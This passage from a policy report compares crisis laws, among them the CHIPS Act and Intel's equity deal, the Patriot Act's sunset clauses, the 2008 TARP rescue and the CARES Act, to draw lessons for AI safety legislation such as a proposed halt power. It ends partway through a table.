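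Intel had won about $7.9 billion for six projects in November 2024, plus roughly $3 billion from a related military programme. In August 2025 the government agreed to release the remaining $8.9 billion in exchange for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each (Price and Liedtke, 2025). The 9.9 percent stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder.

Judging by court papers that WIRED obtained and Stan (2026) summarised in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, Intel did not have much choice about accepting the deal. Intel's notes of a call record a Commerce Department lawyer warning against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. A shareholder is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms,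 including immediate payment. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

For comparing laws, the change to Intel's milestones matters more than the shares. Commerce removed every milestone that Intel had not yet reached and agreed to count the projects as complete once Intel had spent an amount equal to the award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so all six projects counted as complete on the day of the amendment. One of them is a factory in Ohio that Intel was still building in June 2026 and does not plan to open until 2030. The statute requires target dates for completion, but the 2021 text does not define "complete".

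The new deal does contain one condition on Intel's conduct. If Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share. The government's shares have also been a good investment so far, though a volatile one. They were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026).

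Commerce amended the awards of thirteen other companies between January 2025 and April 2026. The results differ according to who wrote the condition.

| Condition | Who wrote it | Position by mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No major expansion of chipmaking in China for ten years | Congress | Still in the statute and the federal rules |
| No buybacks or dividends from grant money | Congress | Still in the statute |
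| Target dates, with recovery for delay | Congress, with dates set by Commerce | Still in the statute, but Commerce removed Intel's remaining milestones |
| Child care for workers | Commerce | Removed from some awards |
| Sharing of unexpected profits | Commerce | Removed for two projects and revised for a third |

Commerce could drop its own conditions by agreement with the companies, and it did. It could not remove requirements that Congress had written into the law, but in Intel's case it interpreted the law in a way that left the target dates with no effect.

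The research part of the act did worse. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided. Most of that money was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which the law still requires. Commerce decided in August 2025 that the nonprofit running the center had been illegal from the start, and the nonprofit laid off its whole staff. A new charter followed in April 2026. The law requires Commerce to set up the center together with the Secretary of Defense, but a month after the new charter, officials had not yet approached the Defense Department. GAO asked for a plan and a timetable, and Commerce agreed.

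Congress never voted for shareholdings as a general policy either. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the act, said it was never meant to have the government take a major stake in Intel or any other large company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). The FRONTIER Act would give its halt power to the same department, Commerce. Its required findings and court review would restrain a Secretary who used that power too readily, but would not compel a Secretary to use it at all.

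### Clean-energy subsidies and the chip tax credit

Long preparation alone does not explain why the CHIPS subsidies lasted. Democrats had worked for more than a year on the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, one week after the CHIPS and Science Act. But in July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill ended the tax credit for electric cars from that October and set early deadlines for the wind and solar credits. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Up in 2029* (2026), a collection of essays on making such policy last, says the administration and the 2025 law "axed large swaths" of the climate programme.

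The same 2025 law raised the chip tax credit from 25 to 35 percent.

Party support might explain that difference, though preparation time does not. Seventeen Republican senators voted for the chip law, and none for the Inflation Reduction Act. The chip law also had a national security argument that appealed to both parties. Two laws are too few to separate these explanations. Even the chip credit is limited to projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026.

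Democrats passed the clean-energy subsidies through reconciliation, and Republicans used the same procedure to cut them. The Byrd rule makes a plain duty to report AI incidents hard to pass through reconciliation, but it would also make that duty hard to repeal that way. A safety duty that exists only as a condition on a subsidy would lack this protection, because a later majority could end the duty by ending the subsidy.

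### The EU AI Act

The European Union drafted its AI Act slowly, with a shock partway through. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, after a white paper and a public consultation. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and placing heavier duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring. It contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, which have no single use.

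OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. A week later, EU member governments agreed their position on the AI Act and left most of the rules for general-purpose systems to a later decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of the underlying models. In November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators settled the matter in December after three days of talks.

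The final act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. These requirements are the part of the act most like the American safety provisions. Legislators wrote them in about a year, after a product had taken them by surprise, and could do so partly because they were adding to a bill already in progress.

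The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Most of the high-risk rules, which had been in the text since 2021, were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

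So the rules with the longest preparation are likely to take effect last. This is a weak argument for legislating quickly, because the high-risk rules cover thousands of companies and the systemic-risk duties cover only a handful. But it suggests that legislators can write a short list of duties for a few large developers fairly quickly, as long as a broader bill is already under way.

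## The Patriot Act: existing proposals, new powers and expiry dates

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Congress could act that quickly partly because officials and legislators had drafted many of the provisions years earlier but failed to get them passed. Congress also put an expiry date on some of the new powers. The renewals and lapses over nearly twenty years show how sunset clauses in a crisis law work in practice.

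### From the attacks to the signature

The Senate passed its first measure on September 13, attaching a Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill after about 30 minutes of debate (Wong, 2005, *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*). Only Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for more time to study it.

Attorney General John Ashcroft brought Congress a much larger draft the following week and wanted it passed within days. The House Judiciary Committee resisted. Four of its Republicans warned against "the impulse to hastily approve wholesale changes" to search, surveillance and immigration law, and the committee wrote its own version, in which the main surveillance powers would have expired at the end of 2003. It also left out a clause that would have let agents search a home and tell the owner later. The sponsors listed by the U.S. House of Representatives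 include Barney Frank, a liberal Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a conservative Republican. The committee approved the bill 36 to 0 on October 3.

The full House never voted on that text. Senate leaders and the administration had negotiated a separate bill that was closer to Ashcroft's draft and had no expiry date. The Senate passed it 96 to 1 on October 11. House leaders then agreed with the White House on a text that followed the Senate bill on most points, and substituted it for the committee's version on October 12, the day of the House vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism*. The House Rules Committee's resolution setting the terms of debate, *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2975* (2001), has the same date, so most members had only hours to read the new text. The House passed the bill 337 to 79.

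Leaders of both chambers reconciled the two bills privately, without the usual formal conference. The House passed the result on October 24 by 357 to 66. The Senate passed it the next day by 98 to 1, with only Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, voting against. Even members who tried to read the bill would have struggled, because it consists largely of words to insert into or delete from older statutes, as the Boston Review points out.

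The committee wrote its safeguards in about two weeks, under the same pressure as everyone else, and both parties voted for them. It lost control of the text when the leaders and the administration negotiated without it, so speed alone doesn't explain what happened to the safeguards.

### Proposals older than the attacks

The Justice Department had asked for several of the Patriot Act's powers before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration sought broader roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress left them out of its 1996 antiterrorism law, then loosened the rules on using them in criminal cases in 1998. The Patriot Act extended roving wiretaps to intelligence investigations.

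In 2000 the Justice Department asked for the orders that let investigators record which numbers a phone dials to cover internet traffic and be valid nationwide. A separate clause, which let investigators delay telling people about a search, had appeared in a methamphetamine bill, but Congress had dropped it. Both proposals became law in October 2001 as part of the Patriot Act. The search clause covers any federal crime, and agents have since used it mostly in drug cases.

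Congress also revived proposals to impose duties on private companies. Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, had introduced a bill in August 2001 to make banks check foreign customers more carefully. A House committee had approved a similar bill in 2000 with the Treasury's support, but banks objected and Phil Gramm, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed it. After the attacks, these proposals became the basis for the act's third title. Banks had to verify their customers' identities, run programmes against money laundering and stop serving foreign banks that had no physical presence anywhere. Congress gave itself a fast procedure for ending the title after three years, but repealed it in 2004 without having used it.

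The banking title is the act's closest parallel to a safety provision for AI companies. It shows that a crisis law can impose lasting duties on an industry that has resisted them. But those duties gave investigators information they wanted, so the administration had its own reason to support them. An administration might likewise support incident reporting for AI developers if security agencies wanted the reports.

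### Which protections survived

The table compares some of the main protections with the position before the final text.

| Protection | Earlier position | Signed act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry date | End of 2003 in the House committee's bill, none in the Senate's | End of 2005, for sixteen surveillance provisions |
| Court approval for obtaining business records | The Justice Department wanted to demand records without a judge | A secret court had to issue an order, but on a very low standard |
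| Time limit on detaining foreign suspects | None in the Justice Department's draft | Charges or deportation proceedings within seven days, with some court review |
| Inspector general | No new duty in the Justice Department's draft | Had to receive civil liberties complaints and report to Congress twice a year |
| Prompt notice of a search | The House committee kept the existing rules | Agents could delay notice, with no expiry date |
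| Limits on national security letters | Records had to concern a foreign power or its agent | Relevance to an investigation was enough, with no expiry date |

National security letters are demands for customer records that the FBI sends to phone companies, banks and others without a judge's approval.

The sunset clause, section 224 of the *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001), applied to only part of the act's second title, on surveillance. It did not apply to the clauses on delayed notice and internet traffic. It did apply to a new right to sue the government for leaking surveillance material, which Frank had added as a protection, so that right would also have ended if Congress had let all sixteen provisions lapse.

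Dick Armey, the House majority leader, did the most to secure the expiry date. He was a conservative Republican who distrusted federal surveillance, and his position gave him influence over what reached the House floor. Feingold, who had no such influence, offered three amendments in the Senate to narrow the new powers. Tom Daschle, his party's leader, asked senators to reject them to avoid reopening the agreement, and none won more than 13 votes.

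### The expiry dates, from 2005 to 2020

By July 2005 the House had passed a bill to make fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent. It would have extended the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, for ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Renewal of Key Patriot Act Powers*. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, argued that nobody had produced evidence to justify further expiry dates.

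In December the House voted 251 to 174, with 44 Democrats in favour, to approve a version negotiated with the Senate, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Sensenbrenner Applauds House Passage of PATRIOT Act Conference Report* (2005). Two days later the bill's supporters in the Senate fell short of the 60 votes they needed. That morning the *New York Times* had revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was wiretapping people in the United States without warrants.

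Congress then passed two short extensions, the second lasting until March 10, 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*. Four Republican senators who had joined the opposition used the time to negotiate modest changes. One change let a recipient of a secret order for records challenge its gag rule after a year. The renewal that Bush signed on March 9 made fourteen provisions permanent and extended the other two to the end of 2009.

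From then on, Congress renewed those two together with a "lone wolf" power from a 2004 law, which allowed surveillance of a foreign suspect with no known link to a terrorist group. It extended all three by two months in December 2009, by a year in February 2010, by three months in February 2011 and by four years that May. The February 2010 extension, *Public Law 111–141* (2010), passed the Senate on a Wednesday and the House on Thursday, and President Obama signed it on Saturday, the day before the deadline. None of these extensions changed how the powers worked.

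In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed that the agency was using section 215, the clause on business records, to collect the phone records of most Americans. Congress ended the bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2, 2015. Under the act, the phone companies kept the records, and the government could ask for those connected to a specific search term, such as a suspect's number. The act also revived the three powers, which had lapsed a day earlier, and extended them until December 2019.

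A spending law then extended the powers for three more months, and they lapsed on March 15, 2020. The House had passed a renewal that month by 278 to 136, and the Senate passed an amended version in May by 80 to 16. President Trump threatened a veto, support in the House collapsed, and the chambers never agreed on a final text. Large majorities in both chambers had voted to keep the powers in some form, but the powers expired by default unless Congress enacted a renewal. The sunset clause still let agents use them in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

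### National security letters and bulk collection

Some Patriot Act powers were due to expire, so Congress had to pass a renewal law in 2006. Members used that law to order the Justice Department's inspector general to review national security letters, which had no expiry date. That review may be the sunset clause's most useful result.

The first review, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), found that the FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000, 39,000 in 2003, 56,000 in 2004 and 47,000 in 2005. A single letter can contain many requests, and the 2004 peak occurred because the FBI used nine letters in one investigation to request information on about 11,100 phone numbers. The FBI was also running many more terrorism investigations than before the attacks, so the looser standard was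 not the only cause of the increase.

The inspector general's staff examined 77 case files in four field offices. In 17 of them, or 22 percent, they found at least one possible violation that the FBI had not reported. Most looked like mistakes, and the staff found no intentional violations in the files. The practice was worse at headquarters, where officials sent phone companies at least 739 "exigent letters" between 2003 and 2005, asking for records on about 3,000 numbers before any subpoena or national security letter existed. The letters stated that agents had already submitted subpoena requests to prosecutors, but the staff checked the paperwork for 25 letters and could not confirm this for any of them.

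The counts that Congress had received were also wrong, because delays in entering data kept almost 4,600 requests out of the FBI's reports. The FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) called the letters "an indispensable investigative tool", and the agents the reviewers interviewed largely agreed. Even a useful power can be badly controlled, and Congress learned about the poor control of these letters only after it had voted on renewal.

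The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified material, reviewed the bulk collection of phone records in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). It found no case in which the programme had changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Its main value was to supply extra leads on known suspects and to show that some foreign plots had no American connection.

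The board's majority also concluded that section 215 did not authorize the programme. Two of the five members disagreed with that conclusion and with the recommendation to end the programme.

The programme's history makes it harder to draw lessons about statutory limits. The NSA began collecting the phone records in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. It moved the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act in May 2006, two months after Congress had tightened that section by requiring records to be relevant to an investigation. A secret court accepted that almost every phone record in the country could count as relevant.

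### Did the sunset clauses work?

The main argument for sunsets is that they require a power's supporters to act to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to act to remove it. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that removing a permanent power usually takes a two-thirds vote, because the president will veto a repeal. If the power has an expiry date, a simple majority can end it by declining to renew it, and the executive has to explain why it still needs the power. The Patriot Act's record suggests that even less than a majority can hold up a renewal. A Senate minority delayed one in 2005, and a disagreement between the chambers stopped one in 2020.

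Lauenroth contrasts this with the authorization to use military force, which Congress passed without an expiry date three days after the September 11 attacks. President Obama later relied on it to fight the Islamic State, and Congress had still not managed to revise it when Lauenroth wrote.

Critics reply that Congress mostly renewed the powers without learning much about them. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* says the 2006 renewal was debated in near-total darkness because the administration gave almost no details of how it used the powers. Members had a little more information before the extensions of 2010 and 2011. The executive branch prepared a five-page summary of the bulk phone programme, which members could read in a secure room but could not copy, and they could not take their notes away. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the summary contained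 no legal analysis, and in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not make it available to the full House.

Berman (2013) goes further in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, arguing that sunsets make matters worse because the promise of a later review persuades doubtful legislators to vote for a sweeping law, and the review then fails to correct it. The first claim is hard to confirm for the Patriot Act, which probably did not need a sunset to pass, since the Senate passed its bill by 96 to 1 without one. The second claim fits the fourteen provisions that became permanent in 2006. The strongest counterevidence is the 2015 reform, which came after Berman's paper.

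Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* gives the most convincing account of that reform. Congress had renewed section 215 seven times since the attacks, and it changed course only after Snowden's disclosures showed the public what the government was doing. The reform came two years later, when the section's expiry date gave reformers a vote they could win. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* suggests that without that deadline Congress might have gone on arguing and left the programme intact. A federal appeals court added to the pressure in May 2015 by ruling that section 215 did not authorize bulk collection.

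### What the case predicts for AI

After a serious AI incident, the first drafts to circulate would probably come from agencies and legislators who had already written them. In 2001 that favoured the Justice Department, which wanted more power. Today's administration has dismissed mandatory AI rules, so its own proposals might start with giving security agencies access to frontier models, or with preempting state laws. The FRONTIER Act would be the main competing draft on catastrophic risks.

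The halt power in that bill seems more likely to survive than the limits on it, because officials who want to stop a dangerous model have little reason to keep them. Having six sponsors from both parties would not protect the limits much, since a unanimous committee could not save the text it had approved in 2001. The limits would need a defender who can hold up the bill, as Armey could. AI developers would have a strong interest in defending the limits, so their prospects are better than those of the limits on surveillance were.

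Secrecy would again be a problem at renewal, because incident reports and test results from frontier models will often contain trade secrets or security information. Congress could have to vote on a halt power without knowing how officials had used it. The inspector general's first report on national security letters came out a year after the Patriot Act renewal that ordered it. An expiry date for AI powers would therefore work better with an independent review due before the vote.

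## The 2008 bank rescue: wide discretion with oversight attached

On September 20, 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft law. It asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets from financial institutions, many of which had lost so much on home loans that others were afraid to lend to them. Section 8 of the U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have barred any court or agency from reviewing what the Secretary of the Treasury did with the money.

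President Bush signed a far longer law thirteen days later. It set up the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and put the Treasury under several new oversight bodies, but it put almost no new limits on the risks banks could take. Congress passed such limits in July 2010, after another 21 months of bargaining.

### The break-the-glass memo

The Treasury had worked out its options months earlier. After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, Phillip Swagel, the department's chief economist, and Neel Kashkari, a colleague, wrote a memo on what officials called "break-the-glass" options. The government could buy the bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans it guaranteed. They had a $500 billion fund in mind.

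Treasury officials did not ask Congress for the fund at first because, as Swagel (2009) explains, Congress would never have approved it while the economy was still growing. The Treasury could propose it only by announcing that the financial system was close to collapse, and "by then it could well be too late". Congress therefore had less than two weeks to consider a plan that officials had been thinking about for half a year.

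### From three pages to the signed act

The table compares the Treasury's draft with the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*.

| Subject | Treasury's request, September 20 | Signed act, October 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets | Mortgage-related assets, and any other financial instrument the Secretary judged necessary for stability |
| Release of the money | All $700 billion at once | $250 billion at once, $100 billion when the president certified a need, and $350 billion unless Congress passed a law against it within 15 days |
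| Court review | None | Courts could overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions, but could rarely stop a purchase |
| Reports to Congress | Within three months, then twice a year | Within 60 days, then every 30 days, with an extra report for each $50 billion committed |
| Watchdogs | None | A special inspector general, a five-member congressional panel, and audits by the Government Accountability Office |
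| Executive pay | No limits | Limits on bonuses and severance pay for the top five executives, depending on how the Treasury bought the assets |
| Shares for taxpayers | None | Warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, from most sellers |
| Losses | No provision | After five years, the president had to propose a way to recover any shortfall from the financial industry |
| Expiry of the power to buy | Two years | End of 2009, which the Secretary could extend to two years |

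Congress gave the Treasury more freedom over what to buy than the Treasury had requested. To use the wider power, the Secretary only had to consult the chairman of the Federal Reserve and notify Congress in writing. Total purchases could also exceed $700 billion. Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) pointed out that the limit applied to purchases outstanding at any one time, so the Treasury could sell an asset and buy another.

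Releasing the money in instalments was a weak check, because the president could veto any law that stopped the last $350 billion. In January 2009 the Senate rejected a resolution to block that money. The House then voted 270 to 155 to block it, but its vote had no effect without the Senate's agreement. A similar disagreement between the two chambers ended the Patriot Act's surveillance powers in 2020, whereas this one allowed the money to be released.

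### The defeat of September 29

Most of the safeguards were in the bill before the House rejected it. By September 22, Christopher Dodd, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had a counter-draft that placed the programme in a new Office of Financial Stability, as the final act does. Willkie's *Competing Administration, Senate and House Versions of Proposed $700 Billion Government Bailout* (2008) compared three rival texts for the law firm's clients before the end of September. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2008), printed on the evening of September 28, already provided for court review, the inspector general, the congressional panel and the recovery of losses.

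Congress could win these terms quickly because the Treasury needed its votes. But the terms mainly restricted the Treasury and put little burden on the banks. During the negotiations, Democrats dropped their demand to let bankruptcy judges reduce the mortgage debt on people's homes, which lenders strongly opposed.

The House defeated the bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, with 133 Republicans and 95 Democrats against. The Dow Jones share index fell 777.68 points that day, or about 7 percent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). Senate leaders then added measures to attract votes. ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008) reported that they raised the limit on federal deposit insurance to $250,000, extended tax breaks for business and energy, and kept the alternative minimum tax from rising in 2009. The tax measures also included an exemption for makers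 of children's wooden arrows.

The Senate passed this version on October 1 by 74 to 25, and the House passed it two days later by 263 to 171. The bill had gained 58 votes in the House, but it is hard to say how many were due to the additions. In *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, Calomiris and Khan (2015) attribute part of the change to the fall in share prices.

The rescue law also included a lasting requirement unrelated to banking, on equal treatment of mental illness in group health plans. Tax measures have to start in the House, so the Senate needed a House bill to amend. It chose H.R. 1424, which the Congressional Record shows was a bill on this subject. Supporters had sought stronger rules of this kind for about a decade, and both chambers had already passed versions. An AI safety provision could become law in the same way during an unrelated crisis, but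 it would probably need to be just as close to passage beforehand.

### Bank shares, car makers and homeowners

The Treasury had justified the money as a way to buy bad mortgage assets. On October 13, ten days after the signing, it announced that it would buy shares in banks. It began with nine of the largest, which held 55 percent of all banking assets, and offered every other eligible bank the same terms, according to Lawson and Kulam's *US Capital Purchase Program*. The terms included warrants and limits on dividends and executive pay.

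On October 26 the Treasury cancelled the asset purchases altogether. Swagel, in a passage quoted by The New Republic, says they would have been too slow. Auctions would probably have bought only $5 billion or $10 billion of assets a month, while estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York suggested that banks might need another $100 billion in capital in a moderate recession and $250 billion or more in a severe one. This is a good argument for discretion, since a law allowing only mortgage purchases would have tied the Treasury to that plan.

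The same discretion let President Bush aid the car industry just after Congress had declined to do so. A rescue bill failed in the Senate in December 2008, and eight days later Bush announced $17.4 billion in TARP loans for General Motors and Chrysler. The act defined a financial institution as "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks, insurers and similar companies, and the administration read this as covering car makers. Indiana pension funds challenged that reading in court. An appeals court held that they had no standing, and the Supreme Court later set the ruling aside as moot, so the challenge did not settle what the definition covered.

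Homeowners lost most from the change of plan. Section 109 of the act required the Treasury to maximise help for borrowers "to the extent that" it acquired mortgages and related assets. Once the Treasury was buying bank shares instead, that duty applied to almost nothing. One of the pay rules had a similar gap, because it denied companies a tax deduction for executive pay above $500,000 only if they sold assets to the Treasury at auction. The Treasury chose to write this limit into its share contracts, but on mortgages the contracts contained only a general promise to work on loan changes under existing programmes. If Congress tied an AI safety duty to one form of aid, officials could avoid the duty, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing another form.

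Helping homeowners was also politically difficult because, according to Swagel, there was little support in Washington for spending public money on people who had taken out risky loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed to cover half of a lender's loss if the lender eased the terms of a loan and the borrower still defaulted. Treasury economists objected that the lender would be paid only if the borrower lost the home. The Obama administration later committed $50 billion of TARP money to mortgage programmes, and about $31 billion of it reached them.

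### The final cost and the inspector general's record

TARP paid out $444 billion and ultimately cost the government $31 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's final report (2024). The mortgage programmes cost $31 billion, almost all of it in grants, and aid to car makers cost $12 billion. Support for financial institutions made a net $9 billion, even after a $15 billion loss on the insurer AIG, and investment partnerships made another $3 billion. Swagel was the office's director by then, but the White House budget office reached nearly the same total.

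In April 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected TARP to cost $356 billion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*. The final cost was near the low end of the outcomes that seemed possible at the start, so expecting the next rescue to be as cheap would be a mistake.

The clause on recovering losses had little effect. It required the president to propose a charge on the financial industry but did not require Congress to vote on one. President Obama proposed a fee on large banks in January 2010, but Congress never adopted it.

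The special inspector general (SIGTARP) had real powers and used them. The *Letter from the Special Inspector General* in its last quarterly report counts 476 criminal defendants and more than $11.4 billion recovered. Courts sent 328 of the defendants to prison, including 75 bankers. Many of the cases involved fraud against the programme or the people it was meant to help. For example, 121 of those convicted had run scams that targeted homeowners. The office could not prosecute much of the reckless lending behind the crisis because it had been legal.

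Congress kept the TARP inspector general's office open until the government had disposed of its last TARP asset, which let investigators work for more than fifteen years. The office of the inspector general for pandemic spending had a fixed end date. It closed in March 2025 with about 40 cases unfinished, according to Government Executive's *End of pandemic inspector general's office could hurt ongoing efforts* (2025).

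The Congressional Oversight Panel, chaired by the law professor Elizabeth Warren, could hold hearings and obtain official data, but it could not change a deal. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid about $254 billion for investments worth $176 billion. Two months later, it called the evidence on TARP's success mixed (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2009). Its reports made the terms of the rescue a public issue, though usually after the Treasury had spent the money.

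### Twenty-one months to Dodd-Frank

The rescue law addressed the causes of the crisis mostly by ordering studies. The panel had to report on regulatory reform by January 20, 2009, and the Treasury by April 30. The Government Accountability Office had to study whether banks had borrowed too much, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had to study accounting rules. The law also explicitly authorized the commission to suspend the rule that made companies value many assets at current market prices. Suspending it would have relaxed a requirement on banks.

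The closest thing to a rule on risk was in the section on executive pay. When the Treasury bought directly from a company and took a meaningful stake in it, the company could not give its top executives incentives to take "unnecessary and excessive risks". The ban applied only while the Treasury held its stake.

The lack of ready legislative text may explain part of the gap. The Treasury had published a plan to reorganise financial regulation in March 2008, after asking for public comments the previous autumn, but it was a long-term outline that Congress could not simply adopt. The Obama administration released its own proposals in June 2009. The House passed a bill that December, the Senate passed another in May 2010, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010.

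Dodd-Frank required regular stress tests, which estimate whether a large bank could survive a severe recession. It restricted banks' trading on their own account, moved many private derivatives trades into clearing houses, and gave regulators a way to wind up a failing financial company. Regulators then had to write several hundred rules, some of which took years, and Congress weakened parts of the act in 2018. Dodd-Frank also cut TARP's limit to $475 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016).

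### The argument over leverage

Critics of this sequence argue that the government gave up its bargaining power by paying first. A bank that is about to fail will accept almost any condition, but it can resist new ones once it has the money. In January 2009, the economics blog The Baseline Scenario made this point about Bank of America, which had completed its purchase of the failing firm Merrill Lynch after the Treasury promised to help. The blog predicted overly generous terms because the bank "now has all the negotiating power". Most of the first nine banks had repaid the Treasury by the end of 2009 and could lobby on Dodd-Frank without owing it anything.

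The government kept some leverage while banks owed it money. In February 2009 Congress rewrote the pay rules for companies already in the programme. At the largest recipients, it banned most bonuses for the top five executives and at least the next 20 highest-paid employees. The Treasury's share contracts allowed this because they let it change the terms without the companies' consent to match new federal law. But Congress exempted bonuses under contracts signed by February 11, and in March AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses under older contracts. Several banks then hurried to repay, partly to escape the pay limits. If a condition on aid to AI developers ended when they repaid the money, they could escape it the same way.

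Defenders of rescuing the banks before writing new rules reply that such rules could have made the panic worse. A bank that had to hold more capital in October 2008 could hardly have raised it from frightened investors. It would have had to lend less or sell assets while prices were falling, which would have hurt other banks. Harsh terms could also have kept stronger banks out of the programme, so that joining became a sign of weakness. Swagel (2015), in *Legal, Political, and Institutional Constraints on the Financial Crisis Policy Response*, credits the share purchases and the FDIC's guarantees of bank funding with convincing markets that the financial system would not collapse. Stiglitz (2011), a severe critic of TARP, testified that it "almost surely" helped pull the economy back from the brink but failed on its wider aims, such as preventing foreclosures and restoring the economy.

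The reply is strong against rules that would have taken effect during the panic, but much weaker against rules that Congress could have passed in October 2008 with a start date two years later. Investors might still have marked down bank shares in expectation of those rules, but the banks would have had time to raise capital. The larger obstacle was that nobody had a finished bill on bank risk, and Congress could not have written one in two weeks.

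Reform still followed the rescue, and public anger about the rescue probably helped Dodd-Frank pass. But because Congress left the new rules until later, they depended on later politics. Even after Democrats gained seats in both chambers in the November 2008 election, the Senate passed the final bill by 60 votes to 39, and 60 was the minimum needed to end debate.

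## The CARES Act: money sent through existing channels

The 2008 rescue paid several hundred banks and a few other large companies. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Congress wanted to get money to tens of millions of workers and millions of small firms within weeks. The CARES Act committed about $2.2 trillion, most of it through existing systems such as state unemployment offices, federal loan guarantees and tax records. The limits of those systems determined much of what Congress could write into the law.

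### From 47–47 to 96–0

Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, released a first framework on March 19, according to the Congressional Record (2020). He needed 60 votes to begin debate on the bill, but on March 22 he got 47, with 47 against. Axios' *Senate's trillion-dollar coronavirus stimulus bill hits speed bump* (2020) reported that Democrats called the bill a corporate slush fund and objected that it gave the Treasury too much freedom and state governments no money. A second attempt the next day also fell short of 60, with 49 votes for and 46 against, although Roll Call's *Crunch time for stimulus bill as US coronavirus cases top 35K* (2020) described that vote as largely a formality because a deal was close.

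McConnell, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reached agreement early on March 25. The Senate passed the bill 96 to 0 late that day, with four senators absent. The House approved it by voice vote on March 27, and President Trump signed it that afternoon, according to Democracy in Action. The final law included $150 billion for state, local and tribal governments. As in 2008, the Senate put its text into an unrelated House bill, this time a bill to repeal a tax on expensive health plans.

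Schumer told the Senate that negotiators had packed "weeks or perhaps months of legislative process into 5 days" (*Middle Class Health Benefits Tax Repeal Act of 2019*, Congressional Record, 2020). The vote was unanimous, even though senators had split 48 to 48 shortly before it over the largest change to unemployment benefits.

### Why everyone got the same $600

State unemployment benefits usually replace about half of a worker's former wage, up to a weekly limit. Democrats entered the negotiations wanting to replace lost wages in full. At a 2021 Senate Finance Committee hearing, *Unemployment Insurance During COVID–19*, Senator Ron Wyden recalled Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia objecting that the states' "Bronze Age technology" could not do the calculation for each worker. Democrats then proposed a flat $600 a week for everyone.

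Republicans gave much the same account. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020) reported that states said they would need six to eight months to limit benefits to each person's former wage. RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) points out that states already calculated every applicant's average weekly wage. But Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) reported that their old mainframes could not use that figure to set a different supplement for each person.

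The $600 was roughly the difference between the average American weekly wage and the average state benefit, which was $378 a week in late 2019. It therefore suited workers on average pay and few others. The table compares two hypothetical workers in a state that pays half of former wages, up to the Massachusetts limit of $823 a week.

| | Cook | Engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
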